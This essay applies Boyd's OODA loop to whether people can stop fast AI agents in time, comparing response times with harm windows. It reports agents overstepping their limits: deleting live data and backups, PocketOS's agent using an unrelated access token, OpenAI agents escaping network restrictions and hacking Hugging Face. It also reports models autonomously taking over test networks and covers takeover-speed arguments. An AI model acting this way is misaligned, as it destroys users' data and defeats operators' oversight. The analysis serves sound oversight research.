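# The OODA Loop and Human Reaction Time: Can People Intervene in Time Against a Fast AI System?

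## Boyd's decision cycle and what it claims about speed

The OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) is a model of how people and organisations act in a conflict. John Boyd (1927–1997), a fighter pilot and colonel in the United States Air Force, developed it over the two decades after he retired in 1975, at first to explain why some aircraft win dogfights and later to explain winning and losing in general. People who write about artificial intelligence often use it to argue that a machine that completes the loop in a fraction of a second will have acted before any person can respond. If so, human supervision of such a machine offers little protection.

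Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself through the software tools and accounts its owner gives it, to clear old files from its servers overnight. At 2:00 the agent misreads an instruction and starts deleting live customer records. The first wrong deletion is recorded in a log, and at 2:01 an alert wakes the engineer on call. The engineer suspects a failing disk, investigates, and by 2:11 has worked out that the agent is the cause. At 2:15 a manager gives permission to cut the agent off. Revoking its access takes until 2:17, eight minutes after the agent deleted the only backup.

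The *response time* is the time from the first detectable sign of trouble until an intervention takes effect, here 17 minutes. Fourteen of those minutes, from the alert to the manager's permission, were *decision latency*, the time people spend noticing, understanding, deciding and authorising. The *harm window* is the time from the first detectable sign to irreversible harm, here nine minutes. An intervention is in time if the response time is shorter than the harm window. The company could have saved its records by responding in under nine minutes, or by arranging its backups so that the agent needed more than 17 minutes to destroy them.

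The engineer in this story was *on the loop*, meaning the agent acted unless a person stopped it. With a person *in the loop*, the agent would have had to wait for approval before each deletion. That would protect the records only if the approver understood each request, and someone would have to stay up all night approving deletions. The loop in these two phrases is the system's own cycle of acting, while Boyd's loop also describes the engineer.

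### From fast transients to the loop

Boyd came to the idea through aircraft design. He and the mathematician Tom Christie had developed energy-manoeuvrability theory, which compares fighters by calculating how each performs at different speeds, altitudes and turning loads. In the early 1970s the Air Force tested two prototype fighters, the YF-16 and the YF-17. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences' *Boyd and Manoeuvre Warfare*, the theory favoured the YF-17, but the test pilots kept reporting that the YF-16 performed better. Boyd concluded that the YF-16 could move more quickly from one manoeuvre to the next because it lost and regained energy (roughly, speed and height) faster.

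Boyd called these quick changes fast transients. The term dates from August 1976, when he wrote *New Conception for Air-to-Air Combat* (Boyd, 1976), prompted by a small NASA contract. According to *Fast transients* (2010), designers had concentrated until about the late 1960s on gaining energy, so that a fighter could fly higher and faster. The new element was the ability to lose energy suddenly as well. A defending pilot who can do this can brake and turn so that a pursuer flies past, and an attacking pilot can use it to stay inside the turn of a defender who tries the same trick.

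Boyd then extended the idea beyond air combat in a briefing called "Patterns of Conflict", which he gave from 1977 and kept revising into 1986, as it grew from 90 minutes to more than four hours. On one slide in *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, the posthumous edition of his briefings, Boyd (2018) argues that to win, one should work at a faster tempo than the adversary or, "better yet", get inside the adversary's cycle of observation, orientation, decision and action. He reasoned that the adversary would then be unable to form mental images that agree with what is happening, and so would become confused.

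In another slide, Boyd puts the same idea in terms of time. One side compresses its own time and stretches out the adversary's, until the adversary can no longer adapt as fast as the situation changes. It does this partly through quick weapons, quick decisions and sudden manoeuvres, and partly by obscuring what the adversary sees and impeding what the adversary tries to do. Boyd expected the adversary to over-react to some things and under-react to others.

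Boyd used the OODA loop for almost two decades without defining it on paper. In *Deconstructing The Essence of Winning and Losing*, Chet Richards, who worked with Boyd on the final version of the loop, reports that the phrase stands on its own on only five of the 319 slides Boyd wrote before his last briefing. Elsewhere in the slides, it nearly always follows the word "inside", as in "operating inside their OODA loops".

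Boyd's drawing of the loop came last. Early in 1995 he mailed Richards a pencil draft and asked him to turn it into a computer graphic. They spent months revising it, mainly discussing which arrows within the orientation part should be solid or dashed and which way they should point. Boyd finally gave up on the distinctions and connected every element to every other. The drawing appears in "The Essence of Winning and Losing", a briefing of only a handful of slides dated 28 June 1995. He finished revising the briefing by January 1996, about fourteen months before his death. Richards thinks Boyd would have drawn further versions had he lived.

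### What the diagram contains

Boyd's sketch has four stages, with observation on the left and action on the right. The 2018 edition of the briefings printed a truncated copy, but Air University's *Errata* shows all the labels. Arrows marked "feed forward" run from each stage to the next. Without its other arrows and the contents of the second stage, the sketch would be the simple circle that most people have in mind.

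During observation, the observer takes in outside information, unfolding circumstances, the results of their own interaction with the environment, and feedback from earlier decisions and actions. At 2:01, the engineer observed an alert and a log. After trying a first fix, the engineer would also have observed its effects.

Orientation is where a person makes sense of all this. Boyd put five things into it, every one connected to the rest. Brown and Osinga (2025), in *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals*, a collection of Boyd's lectures and slides with commentary, go through them:

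- Genetic heritage is the body that a person brings to the situation. Brown and Osinga count its present state as well, so that a bad night's sleep or a hangover belongs here.
- Cultural traditions include those of a family, a country, a profession and a workplace.
- Previous experiences may be one's own or other people's, which is why officers read military history and football players watch recordings of their opponents.
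- New information covers both what is happening at the moment and developments in one's field.
- Analysis and synthesis means taking old ideas apart and putting the pieces together in a new way. Boyd's favourite illustration was a snowmobile, a machine that somebody made by combining parts of earlier inventions.

Boyd thought orientation was the most important of the four stages because it "shapes observation, shapes decision, shapes action", and what a person then observes shapes it in turn. Orientation can take a long time. In the invented case, the engineer had the alert at 2:01 but didn't have the right explanation until 2:11. An engineer who had spent the previous month replacing faulty disks would probably have taken longer, because that experience would have led them to suspect the wrong cause.

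Boyd wrote "hypothesis" under "decision" and "test" under "action". On this view, a decision is a guess about what will work, and acting on it tests the guess. Both stages feed back into observation, so the actor learns from the result and starts again from a changed position. Brown and Osinga point out that the process has no real beginning, since all its parts operate continuously.

The two remaining arrows, both marked "implicit guidance and control", start from orientation. One runs back to observation and represents how people's expectations affect where they look and how they interpret what they see. The other runs forward to action, bypassing decision. Trained people take this route when they act at once, without weighing alternatives or waiting for an order. Richards (2020), in *Boyd's OODA Loop*, an article in the Norwegian journal *Necesse*, says that most actions during a conflict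 should happen this way. A loop that requires an explicit decision in every cycle cannot represent them.

People have to develop the short cut before they need it. Boyd spoke of an "implicit repertoire" of skills, which people acquire from situations they have already met. Members of a team can share one. His examples were sports teams and families, whose members can act together without saying much because they have spent so much time together. He advised commanders to have leaders and subordinates interact constantly with the outside world and with one another until they saw things in much the same way. Superiors could then leave subordinates free to act and still expect their actions to fit together. In the invented case, an engineer trusted in this way would not have spent four minutes getting permission.

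Boyd also recognized that the repertoire has limits. People have to think through unfamiliar events and unforeseen change, using analysis and synthesis, so the fast route suits only the kinds of trouble they have met or rehearsed. Someone who takes it in a situation that only looks familiar will quickly do the wrong thing.

### Why acting inside a loop should confuse as well as delay

The popular version of the theory leaves most of this out. In that version, each side repeats a cycle of four steps, and the faster side wins. Robinson, in *The Korean War and the OODA Loop*, quotes the historian Martin van Creveld, who compares the loser to a chess player who gets one move for every two the opponent makes. That would be a severe handicap, but the slower player can still see the whole board.

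Boyd had in mind a worse case, in which a defender notices an attack and begins to work out what it means, but the attacker does something else before the defender has finished. The defender's response then suits a situation that has passed, so it fails or has some unexpected effect. Now the defender has to interpret a new event and explain the failure, and has reason to doubt the picture on which the response was based. If the attacker keeps this up, the defender begins each round with a less accurate picture of the situation. Richards suggests imagining a cat playing with a mouse, and the state of the mouse after 15 or 20 seconds.

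Operating inside an opponent's loop thus means changing the situation before the opponent has made sense of the previous change. Boyd never formally defined the phrase. According to Richards, he came closest in a slide about acting more inconspicuously, more quickly and more irregularly than the other side, which makes speed one of three elements. Richards links the other two to an old distinction in Chinese military writing between *cheng*, the expected move, and *chi*, the surprise. The expected move holds the opponent's attention while the attacker prepares the surprise. When the surprise comes fast, the opponent freezes for a moment without a workable picture of events, and the attacker can act with little fear of a reply.

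Delay reduces the time a defender has, and confusion reduces what the defender can do with it.

Richards raises several objections to the popular version. The most damaging comes from Jim Storr, a British officer, who calculated that an army division's loop would have to last at least 36 hours, because planning an operation takes at least 12 hours and carrying it out apparently takes 24. But divisions reacted far faster in the Gulf War and other recent operations. Storr's explanation was that armies observe, orient and act continuously and make decisions now and then, rather than waiting to finish acting before they observe again. He concluded that "there is no OODA loop" and thought the idea of getting inside the enemy's decision cycle was deeply flawed.

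The other objections concern cases where being slow is an advantage. Insurgents often slow a war down to let conditions turn in their favour. Richards also cites a 1995 paper on car design, which found that a firm can finish a car sooner by delaying its decisions, because not having to reopen them saves more time than making them quickly.

Richards replies that these criticisms apply to the circular diagram and not to Boyd, who he says never drew it and never claimed that going round any loop faster gave a decisive advantage. As far as the written record goes, he is right that Boyd never drew the circle, and the 1995 drawing does answer Storr's point about continuous activity. But the claim about speed is too generous to Boyd, whose own slide recommends a faster tempo as a way to win, even if it goes on to recommend something better. Richards himself reports that for about 20 years Boyd described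 the loop in conversation much as the popular version does, so the misreading has a basis in Boyd's own account. The Marine Corps Association's *Evolving the OODA Loop for Strategy* gives a fair statement of the mature view, crediting Boyd with stressing relative tempo over simply acting faster.

The better version makes it harder to compare a person with a machine. If all four activities go on at once and each affects the others, there is no single cycle to time, so one cannot subtract an agent's one-second loop from an engineer's ten-minute loop. Response time and harm window can be compared this way because each has a definite start and end.

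It is also uncertain how far the theory applies outside war. The abstract of *Boyd's OODA Loop* limits the intended readers to leaders of teams in zero-sum conflicts, where one side's gain is the other's loss and survival or independence may be at stake. An agent that deletes the wrong files is not fighting anyone. Still, Richards judges whether someone is inside an opponent's loop by the effects, and a malfunction can have some of those effects. At 2:09, while the engineer was still checking disks, the situation changed so that a backup could no longer repair the damage. A plain malfunction lacks deliberate deception and irregularity. It often keeps doing the same thing, so an engineer who comes to understand it can catch up. An agent that anticipated the engineer's moves would be closer to the opponent Boyd described.

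### The evidence from Korea

Many readers took the air war over Korea as proof of the theory. Between 1950 and 1953, American pilots in F-86 Sabres fought Soviet, Chinese and North Korean pilots in MiG-15s. At the end of the war, the American air command in the region reported destroying ten MiGs for every Sabre it lost. The ratio was puzzling because the two aircraft seemed about equal in their specifications. Boyd, who had flown Sabres in Korea, noted that the MiG climbed and accelerated better, and he did not think superior American training could explain so large a margin.

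Boyd credited two features of the Sabre. Its bubble canopy gave the pilot a better view, which helped observation and orientation. Its hydraulic controls, which he compared to power steering in a car, let the pilot act on a decision sooner. In his account, the Sabre pilot got through the cycle faster, and the MiG pilot fell behind and lost track of the fight. Boyd told an Air Force interviewer in 1977 that the ratio was about 11 to 1, and he repeated the figure in a 1978 briefing. Journalists and strategists repeated the example for decades. Both Richards and Frans Osinga, the Dutch air force officer who wrote the fullest study of Boyd's sources, used the 10:1 figure in earlier books.

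Historians now doubt it. Robinson collects the later estimates, including those of the American officer Walter Kross and the historians Kenneth Werrell, Douglas Dildy, Warren Thompson and Thomas McKelvey Cleaver.

| Estimate | What it covers | MiG-15s destroyed per Sabre lost |
|---|---|---|
| US Far East Air Forces | Whole war | 10 |
| Kross | June 1950 to December 1952 | 4.9 |
| Kross | Last six months of the war | 20 |
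| Werrell | Whole war | 8.2 |
| Dildy and Thompson | Whole war | 5.8 |
| Dildy and Thompson | Against two elite Soviet divisions | 1.4 |
| Dildy and Thompson | Against all other MiG-15 units | 9.1 |
| Cleaver | Whole war | 1.1 to 1.5 |

The estimates vary widely, and Michael Napier, another historian of the air war, declines to give one. He considers a direct comparison misleading because MiGs fought bombers and many other types of aircraft, while Sabres fought only MiGs. There are fairly clear reasons to distrust the original number. According to Cleaver, a Sabre that got home did not count as a combat loss, even if it was so badly damaged that it never flew again. By 1952 the Air Force accepted gun-camera film as proof of a kill when nobody had seen the MiG go down. Official records attribute only 110 of 224 Sabre losses to enemy action, a proportion that the Russian historian Igor Seidov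 finds suspicious.

Many of the genuine victories also had little to do with decision cycles. A design flaw could make the MiG flip over and spin at very high speeds, and some pilots who were firing at the time probably took the credit. American pilots also waited above Chinese airfields and attacked MiGs as they took off or landed. Seidov attributes almost half the losses of two Soviet divisions between January and August 1952 to attacks during takeoff or landing. Those divisions were inexperienced replacements, because the Soviets rotated whole units and sent the veterans home together. Boyd saw only the end of the air war. He arrived in late March 1953, when the Sabres had the advantage in numbers and Soviet pilots were avoiding combat, and he flew 29 missions out of a full tour of about 100.

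The split in Dildy and Thompson's figures is more informative than the total. Sabres did more than six times better against other pilots than against elite Soviet ones. They had the same canopies and powered controls against both groups, so the cockpit cannot explain much of the difference. Improved Sabre models and ambushes over airfields may explain some of it, and Robinson emphasizes training and experience. Boyd treats experience as part of orientation, so the figures fit his later emphasis on orientation better than his own account of the Sabre. However, this interpretation was made after the fact, and the figures do not test his model.

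### Robinson, Hankins and Brown

Robinson, an Australian army reserve officer and historian, once accepted the ratio himself. In *The Blind Strategist* (2021), he wrote that the OODA loop explained the 10:1 result, although he criticised Boyd on other grounds. He argued that Boyd based his ideas about manoeuvre warfare on the self-serving memoirs of German generals and on the British writer Basil Liddell Hart, and kept those ideas after the evidence turned against them. In July 2023 Michael Hankins, who wrote a history of the F-15 and F-16, told Robinson that the figure was almost certainly wrong and that the true ratio was probably much lower, though still in the Americans' favour. Robinson thanked him in print and withdrew the claim. He now thinks the loop cannot explain the outcome of those fights, but he still finds it valuable and cites Hankins's remark that many fighter pilots continue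 to use it.

By then Brown (2021), a Marine officer who has written a history of Boyd's influence on the Corps, had already replied at length to the book in *Opportunity Lost*. He accuses Robinson of ignoring the Boyd papers held by the Marine Corps. His strongest argument concerns dates. Robinson's charge depends on meetings in 1979 and 1980 at which former German generals contradicted Boyd's group, and on Boyd's failure to revise his views afterwards. The version of "Patterns of Conflict" that Robinson examined dates from 1978, before the meetings. The archive holds 33 sets of slides for that briefing, several of them later, and 44 sets for the other briefings, all from after 1980. Brown also found a recording in which Boyd calls Liddell Hart's book "a lot of garbage". Robinson's evidence therefore doesn't show that Boyd knowingly misled people. But Brown's reply doesn't show that the later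 slides dealt with the generals' objections, and he accepts that Robinson's quotations from the meetings raise valid questions about the theory.

Brown denies that the loop came from Korea. In the early 1980s Boyd read a critique that traced it to the Sabre and the MiG, and wrote in the margin that it came from the flight tests of the YF-16 and YF-17. His word should probably settle where he got the idea, but replacing Korea with the flight tests does less to show that the idea is true than Brown implies. Boyd went on using the Sabre as an example. As late as 1989 he told an audience that it was in a sense a better aeroplane than the MiG, particularly if one examined the two through the OODA loop. By then he was using the theory to support an example that had once served as evidence for it. The evidence from the flight tests consists of pilots' reports on two aircraft, interpreted by a man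 who had helped to create one of them.

### Speed against a particular opponent

Boyd's account is therefore better treated as a guide to what to look for than as an established law of conflict. It gives no figure for how much faster one side must be or how much confusion a given lead will cause. Two of its claims are still worth adopting, and neither depends on the kill ratio.

Speed is meaningful only relative to an opponent or a process. A seventeen-minute response would be excellent against an agent that needed a day to do lasting damage, but it was useless against one that needed nine minutes. People may have plenty of time to stop a very fast machine if it cannot quickly do anything irreversible, but no time to stop a slower one with access to the only backup.

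The other is that speed depends on orientation, most of which people build beforehand. The engineer lost more time finding the right explanation than on anything else that night. Faster alerts could have saved a minute at most. An engineer who had rehearsed responding to a runaway agent might have recognised the problem from the first lines of the log, and one with standing permission to suspend any suspected agent could have suspended this one at 2:02 and checked the disks afterwards.

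## How fast AI systems act, and the argument that people will be too slow

Most people who worry about fast machines have more in mind than one agent and one set of customer records. In 2024 Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the likely effects of AI, wrote out the general case with two co-authors. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* concerns existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its prospects. It has four premises:

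1. Advances in AI may bring very rapid changes in AI itself, in other technologies and in society.
2. Faster change leaves people with less control, because people need time to make choices that are better than random.
3. Events could become so fast that people have a negligible part in them.
4. If people have no continuing part in choosing the future, it will probably be bad by human standards.

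Grace's broad idea of control includes noticing a problem while it is small, preparing for one that has not happened yet, changing course, and understanding a situation before choosing a response. She compares responding in time to stopping a car. The car covers part of its stopping distance before the driver reacts, and better brakes don't shorten that part.

The words "may" and "could" make the first and third premises easy to accept, but they also weaken the conclusion, so the argument establishes only that there is some risk. Estimating how much risk requires knowing how fast the relevant events happen, which varies from one kind of event to another.

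### Actions, AI development and social change

An AI system may take a single harmful action too quickly for its operators to prevent the harm. The night-time deletion of customer records was one such case. The people who have to respond are engineers, who have minutes or hours to do so.

AI development may be so fast that new systems arrive before developers and regulators have learned to control the previous ones. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, quoted by AI Impacts, warns that if little time passes between the first serious warnings and the arrival of highly capable agents, researchers and governments will have little time to act.

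Some evidence suggests that AI development is outrunning expectations. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models on cybersecurity tasks, which it grades by how long a human expert would need to complete them. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of task a leading model could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its November 2025 estimate of the doubling time was eight months, and newer models have since beaten the February projection too. If the 4.7-month doubling time held during the two years it might take to draft a regulation, models would by the end be able to complete tasks more than 30 times as long. However, these figures measure the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not how quickly it does them.

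Social change may also be too fast, including change that comes from new weapons or other inventions that AI helps to produce. Anders Sandberg's *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, a 2018 paper on the consequences of faster computing, describes two risks. One is a policy vacuum, when somebody must act but no policy exists because making one still takes as long as it always did. The other is an exhausted "change budget". Sandberg thinks people and organisations can absorb only so much change in a given time before they lose what made them worth preserving, even if they could have absorbed the same change gradually.

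AI Impacts lists several objections, most of which apply to these two larger versions of the argument. It is unclear that AI will speed up progress much more than other technologies have, or that deliberate steering has had much to do with civilisation's survival so far. The same reasoning also seems to apply to many technologies that turned out not to threaten anyone's existence, so it may be a poor guide to which ones deserve worry.

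People often slide from one version to another, but each needs its own evidence. A doubling time for AI capabilities won't tell an engineer how many minutes there are to stop a particular agent, and an agent that wipes a database in seconds is no evidence that parliaments cannot keep up. For someone judging a particular system, a narrower argument will do:

1. An AI system will sometimes start to do something harmful that its operators did not intend.
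2. In some of these cases the harm window will be shorter than the operators' response time.
3. In those cases, unless something other than the operators stops the system, the harm will happen whatever they decide.

This version of the argument assumes nothing about the fate of humanity, and people can test its second premise by measurement. One side of the comparison is how fast the AI system acts.

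### Speed superintelligence and takeoff

The largest figures in this debate come from comparing brains with computer hardware. A neuron fires at most about 1,000 times a second, while the transistors in an ordinary processor switch billions of times a second. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the dangers of advanced AI, drew on gaps like this in a 2008 chapter, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", to argue that it would be physically possible to build a brain that computed a million times as fast as a human one. Such a brain would do a year's thinking in about 31 seconds and a thousand years' thinking in under nine hours.

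In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the name "speed superintelligence" to a system that can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. He observed that the outside world would seem to run in slow motion to such a mind, so he expected it to prefer working with digital objects.

However, switching rates are a poor measure of thinking speed. A present-day model needs an enormous number of transistor operations to produce one word, which cancels most of the speed advantage. Measured gaps are far smaller than a millionfold. Digital Today, a South Korean technology news site, reports that when the AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the spring of 2026, the model finished one reverse-engineering task (working out what a program does without its source code) in 10 minutes and 22 seconds. The institute thought a human expert might need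 about 12 hours, or about 70 times as long. The task probably made the news because the gap was so large.

Bostrom also distinguished three speeds of takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. The boundaries depend on what people would have time to do. In Sandberg's summary, society can give a considered response to a slow takeoff. In a moderate one, people have no time for deep deliberation but can still start "cached" actions planned in advance. A fast one is over before human decisions can matter.

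Sandberg calls it conjectural whether a takeoff will happen, but the definitions are still useful because they classify an event by the responses that remain possible. An engineer with a rehearsed procedure and permission to use it has ample time to respond to a process that takes an hour, while a legislature has far too little. The cached actions are also much like the repertoire that Boyd wanted people to build before a conflict.

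### The cybernetic gap

Whether an operator can control a fast system depends on how quickly the operator can correct it relative to how quickly it changes. The operator does not need to match the system's speed of thought.

A boat, for example, responds late to the rudder, so a person who reacts slowly corrects for a position the boat has already left. Each correction goes too far, and the boat swings from side to side. In engineering terms, a delayed controller works from old data, as if it checked the system only now and then. When the controller becomes fast enough, the swinging stops. Sandberg calls this a "cybernetic feedback shift" and points out that it can also happen in reverse. If the system speeds up and the controller does not, control can fail quite suddenly, and a controller that has lost track of the system may be worse than none.

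Sandberg uses "cybernetic gap" to mean the difference between the speed of a computing process and the speed of whatever controls it. He distinguishes it from an "ethical gap", the difference between the speed of computing and the speed at which people can decide what computing should be used for. An empire had a cybernetic gap if a rebellious province could raise an army before troops arrived from the capital, and many empires dealt with this by giving local governors the power to act. Cars have a cybernetic gap too, because no driver could decide whether to inflate an airbag in time. A control unit closes the gap by deciding within 15 to 30 milliseconds of the start of a crash.

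One of the better objections to Grace's second premise, which AI Impacts includes, is that AI will probably also speed up the detection of dangers and the response to them. If a process and its controller both become ten times as fast, the controller can keep up as well as it did before. Automated monitors may be fast enough to intervene in time when people can't.

Speed can also cause people to lose control in other ways. Each part of a system may behave well while the whole does something nobody wanted, or parts that need to act together may act at the wrong times. Reacting faster doesn't help with either problem if the operator can see only one part.

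An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, uses Boyd's loop to describe the gap between machine and human speed. It argues that AI tools can cut the time a military team spends observing and orienting to almost nothing, but that the cycle runs at human speed as long as a person decides. The conclusion is sound, but the reasoning depends on the circular version of the loop. The person who must act on a machine's analysis is not yet oriented when the machine finishes it. That person still has to understand the recommendation or approve it without understanding it, and the article itself warns that people under pressure do the latter.

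### How to time an agent

An AI agent works in rounds. The model receives a description of the situation and issues an instruction. A tool, such as a database, a web browser or a robot arm, carries the instruction out, and the result goes back to the model for the next round. Dong, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Embodied Agents*, a survey of robots under the control of general-purpose models, give a formula for the time one decision takes:

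T ≈ N × (t_model + t_tool + t_net)

N is the number of calls to the model. The three times are how long the model's computation, the tool and the network take in each call. The same sum works for a whole task if the calls come one after another.

Suppose the agent in the invented case needed 40 calls to reach the point where no backup could help. If each call took 10 seconds in the model, 3.4 seconds in the tool and 0.1 seconds on the network, the 40 calls took 540 seconds, which is the nine minutes in the story.

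Dong and colleagues report that a general-purpose model takes seconds per decision and that one call to a large model can take tens of seconds, so ten seconds per step is a realistic figure. At that speed, a person could follow a single agent doing simple tasks and might even have time to object. Specialised models are much faster, and one type, which learns to control robots directly, decides in about 0.2 seconds.

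In robotics, general-purpose models are often too slow for the world around them. On one set of simulated tasks, between 8 and 76 seconds of robot motion took an average of 55 minutes of computation. Many simulators pause while the model computes, so the delay does no harm there, but a real conveyor belt keeps moving. In a test called RT-Safe, researchers compared the two conditions. The robots completed about as many tasks with the world running as with it paused (94.1% and 91.3%), but they had 12.3 times as many collisions. The share of tasks they finished without any safety incident fell from 19.8% to 0.7%. These robots were acting on pictures of a scene that had since changed, much as Boyd wanted an enemy pilot to do.

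Time per step can still give a false sense of safety, because one step can contain many actions. A model can write a short program and run it, and the program works at the speed of software. ClawBeat's *'I broke something'* (2026) describes an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Code that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, or nearly 480 a second. No current model works through files one by one at that rate, so the agent must have issued commands that each covered many files. A person watching would have had only a few commands to object to, perhaps just one.

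Running more copies of an AI system also adds speed when the work can be divided among them. Many processors can add up a long list of numbers far faster than one can, because they can add different pairs at the same time. But copies cannot shorten a chain in which each step needs the result of the one before. Sandberg gives the example of calculating the paths of three bodies that attract one another, where each moment depends on the last. Similarly, copies of an agent can split up a search of a network for weak points, but if they must get through a single barrier to find out what lies behind it, they have to wait until one of them does.

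*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes a case from a Google Cloud and Mandiant report in which a financial company gave an accounting agent access to its billing databases. The agent came across a corrupted ledger entry, and when the tool that should have handled it failed, the agent repeatedly tried to force a correction. In under an hour it made more than 15,000 paid requests to other software and ran up about $50,000 in charges. That is more than four requests a second, so either each request was much shorter than a typical call to a large model or several ran at once. Because the charges built up steadily, someone who stopped the agent after ten minutes would have saved most of the money.

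The speed of a system therefore depends on how long one step takes, how many steps must happen one after another, how many copies run at once, and how long each step waits for something outside the model. How much a single step can do matters at least as much for safety.

### Hours to break into a network

The best recent timings for a long and harmful task come from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports results from the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network used to test whether models can carry out attacks. Unlike in earlier ranges, the institute had not planted a way in. Both of OpenAI's Astra models took over the network without human help in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the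 times and the cost of running the models.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The institute and a security firm had spent five months designing, building and securing the range.

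Fifteen hours is a long time by the standards of the million-fold argument, and long enough for a company to wake several engineers and hold a meeting. But the test doesn't show how long the harm window was, because nobody was looking for the first sign of trouble. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the models' safeguards against cyberattacks were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Defenders might have most of the 15 hours if the attacker's first probes set off an alarm, but only minutes if nothing looked wrong until the last few steps.

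Different conditions could have made the takeover slower or faster. Without the setup error, the models would probably have needed longer. If defenders had been present, a model might have had to move slowly to avoid notice, or it might have hurried once somebody noticed it. Whether taking over a network leads to irreversible harm also depends on what the attacker does next.

The times are falling quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra needed little more than a third of its predecessor's median time. In earlier tests, the AI Security Institute had seven models attempt a 32-step attack on a corporate network, each with the same limit on text. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026, 9.8. The best single run reached step 22. A human expert would have needed about 6 hours to get that far and 14 hours for the whole attack. No model finished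 the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until April 2026. A company that sets its alarms and staffing by the December figures will probably need to revise them within months.

An attacker could also run many copies at once for little money. Constantin reports that the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. The twelve runs had a median length of 15.4 hours and a minimum of 5.3, so they took at least 124 hours in total. Some must have overlapped, because four days have only 96 hours. At roughly $11 an hour, running a hundred copies against a hundred networks would cost about $17,000 if each ran for the median time. No single attack would be faster, but the defenders might have to share the same few experts across all of the attacks.

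Two incidents at OpenAI suggest that an AI system need not be fast to stay ahead of people. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) gives the times for one on 20 September 2026. An agent in training found a gap in its network restrictions and began sending questions to an outside chatbot. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the first question got through, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it did not. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert, or about 2 hours and 40 minutes after the first question got through.

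The other incident lasted much longer. In July, OpenAI models got around their controls and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days* (Moon, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the agent had been loose for a week before the company noticed. Even a fairly slow human intruder could have acted in that time, so the problem wasn't that the agent thought too quickly for people to follow.

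### The slowness of the outside world

The best objection to the argument from speed is that faster thinking shortens only the part of a job that consists of thinking. The rest is waiting for a sensor to register something, a machine to move, an experiment to finish or a person to reply. If waiting takes up a fraction *w* of the job's time, even infinitely fast thinking can make the job at most 1/*w* times as fast. If 5% of the time is waiting, the limit is 20 times as fast. Computer engineers call this rule Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much they can gain from extra processors.

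In the invented case, the agent spent 400 of its 540 seconds running the model and 140 waiting for tools and the network. A model a million times as fast would cut the total to 140 seconds, so the agent would do its damage less than four times as fast.

Some of the waiting follows from physics. Sandberg thinks computing can still become faster by many orders of magnitude, but signals already travel at close to the speed of light, which nothing can exceed. In optical fibre they travel at about 70% of that speed, so a signal from London to New York and back takes about 53 milliseconds. A three-gigahertz processor goes through roughly 160 million cycles in that time, so a mind spread across continents would spend much of its time waiting for its own messages.

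Sensors and machinery also limit how fast an AI system can act. A camera that takes more pictures per second catches less light in each, until random noise obscures the image. Large machines respond slowly, and a faster controller just completes more cycles while the machine moves. Sandberg concludes that fast computing benefits small systems with strong signals more than large ones that depend on weak or uncertain signals. Physical limits also give people time in a nuclear crisis, because a faster computer at the launch site would not shorten a missile's flight. By his figures, a missile takes about 30 minutes to travel between Moscow and Washington, about long enough for a telephone call between the two sides, but only five between Islamabad and Delhi.

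Information can also be slow to arrive. A system cannot know that something has happened until enough evidence has come in, so very fast decisions are often based on very little evidence. This limit protects people less than the others, because a system can act without waiting for the evidence. In 2013 the Israeli military tweeted about the Yom Kippur War of 40 years earlier, and oil prices jumped. Any person or program competing to trade first would not have had time to check the tweet.

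The objection is strong against stories in which an AI system transforms the physical world overnight. An AI system that had to build factories, grow cells or win over a government would leave signs for weeks or months, however quickly it planned.

### Harm inside computer networks

Most of these limits on speed are weak or absent when the harm takes place entirely inside computer networks. There, an AI system observes by reading logs and files, which takes almost no time, and acts by sending commands to other software. If each tool call in the invented case took 0.1 seconds instead of 3.4, the agent would need 408 seconds with a present-day model and 8 seconds with one a million times as fast. The faster model would do the damage about fifty times as quickly, and no engineer could respond within 8 seconds. Computer worms, which copy themselves from machine to machine, spread quickly for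 the same reason, even though they have no intelligence.

A real agent has already done comparable damage at present-day speeds. PocketOS is a small company that makes software for managing rentals. In late April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, gave a routine task to an agent running in the coding tool Cursor on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026), the agent was working in a staging environment, a practice copy that should have kept the live system safe. When a credential did not match, the agent looked for a workaround without asking and found an access token in an unrelated file.

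The agent then deleted the company's live database and its backups with a single call to the company's cloud provider, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The deletion took nine seconds. The OECD's record of AI incidents lists a 30-hour outage and significant loss of data (*AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, 2026).

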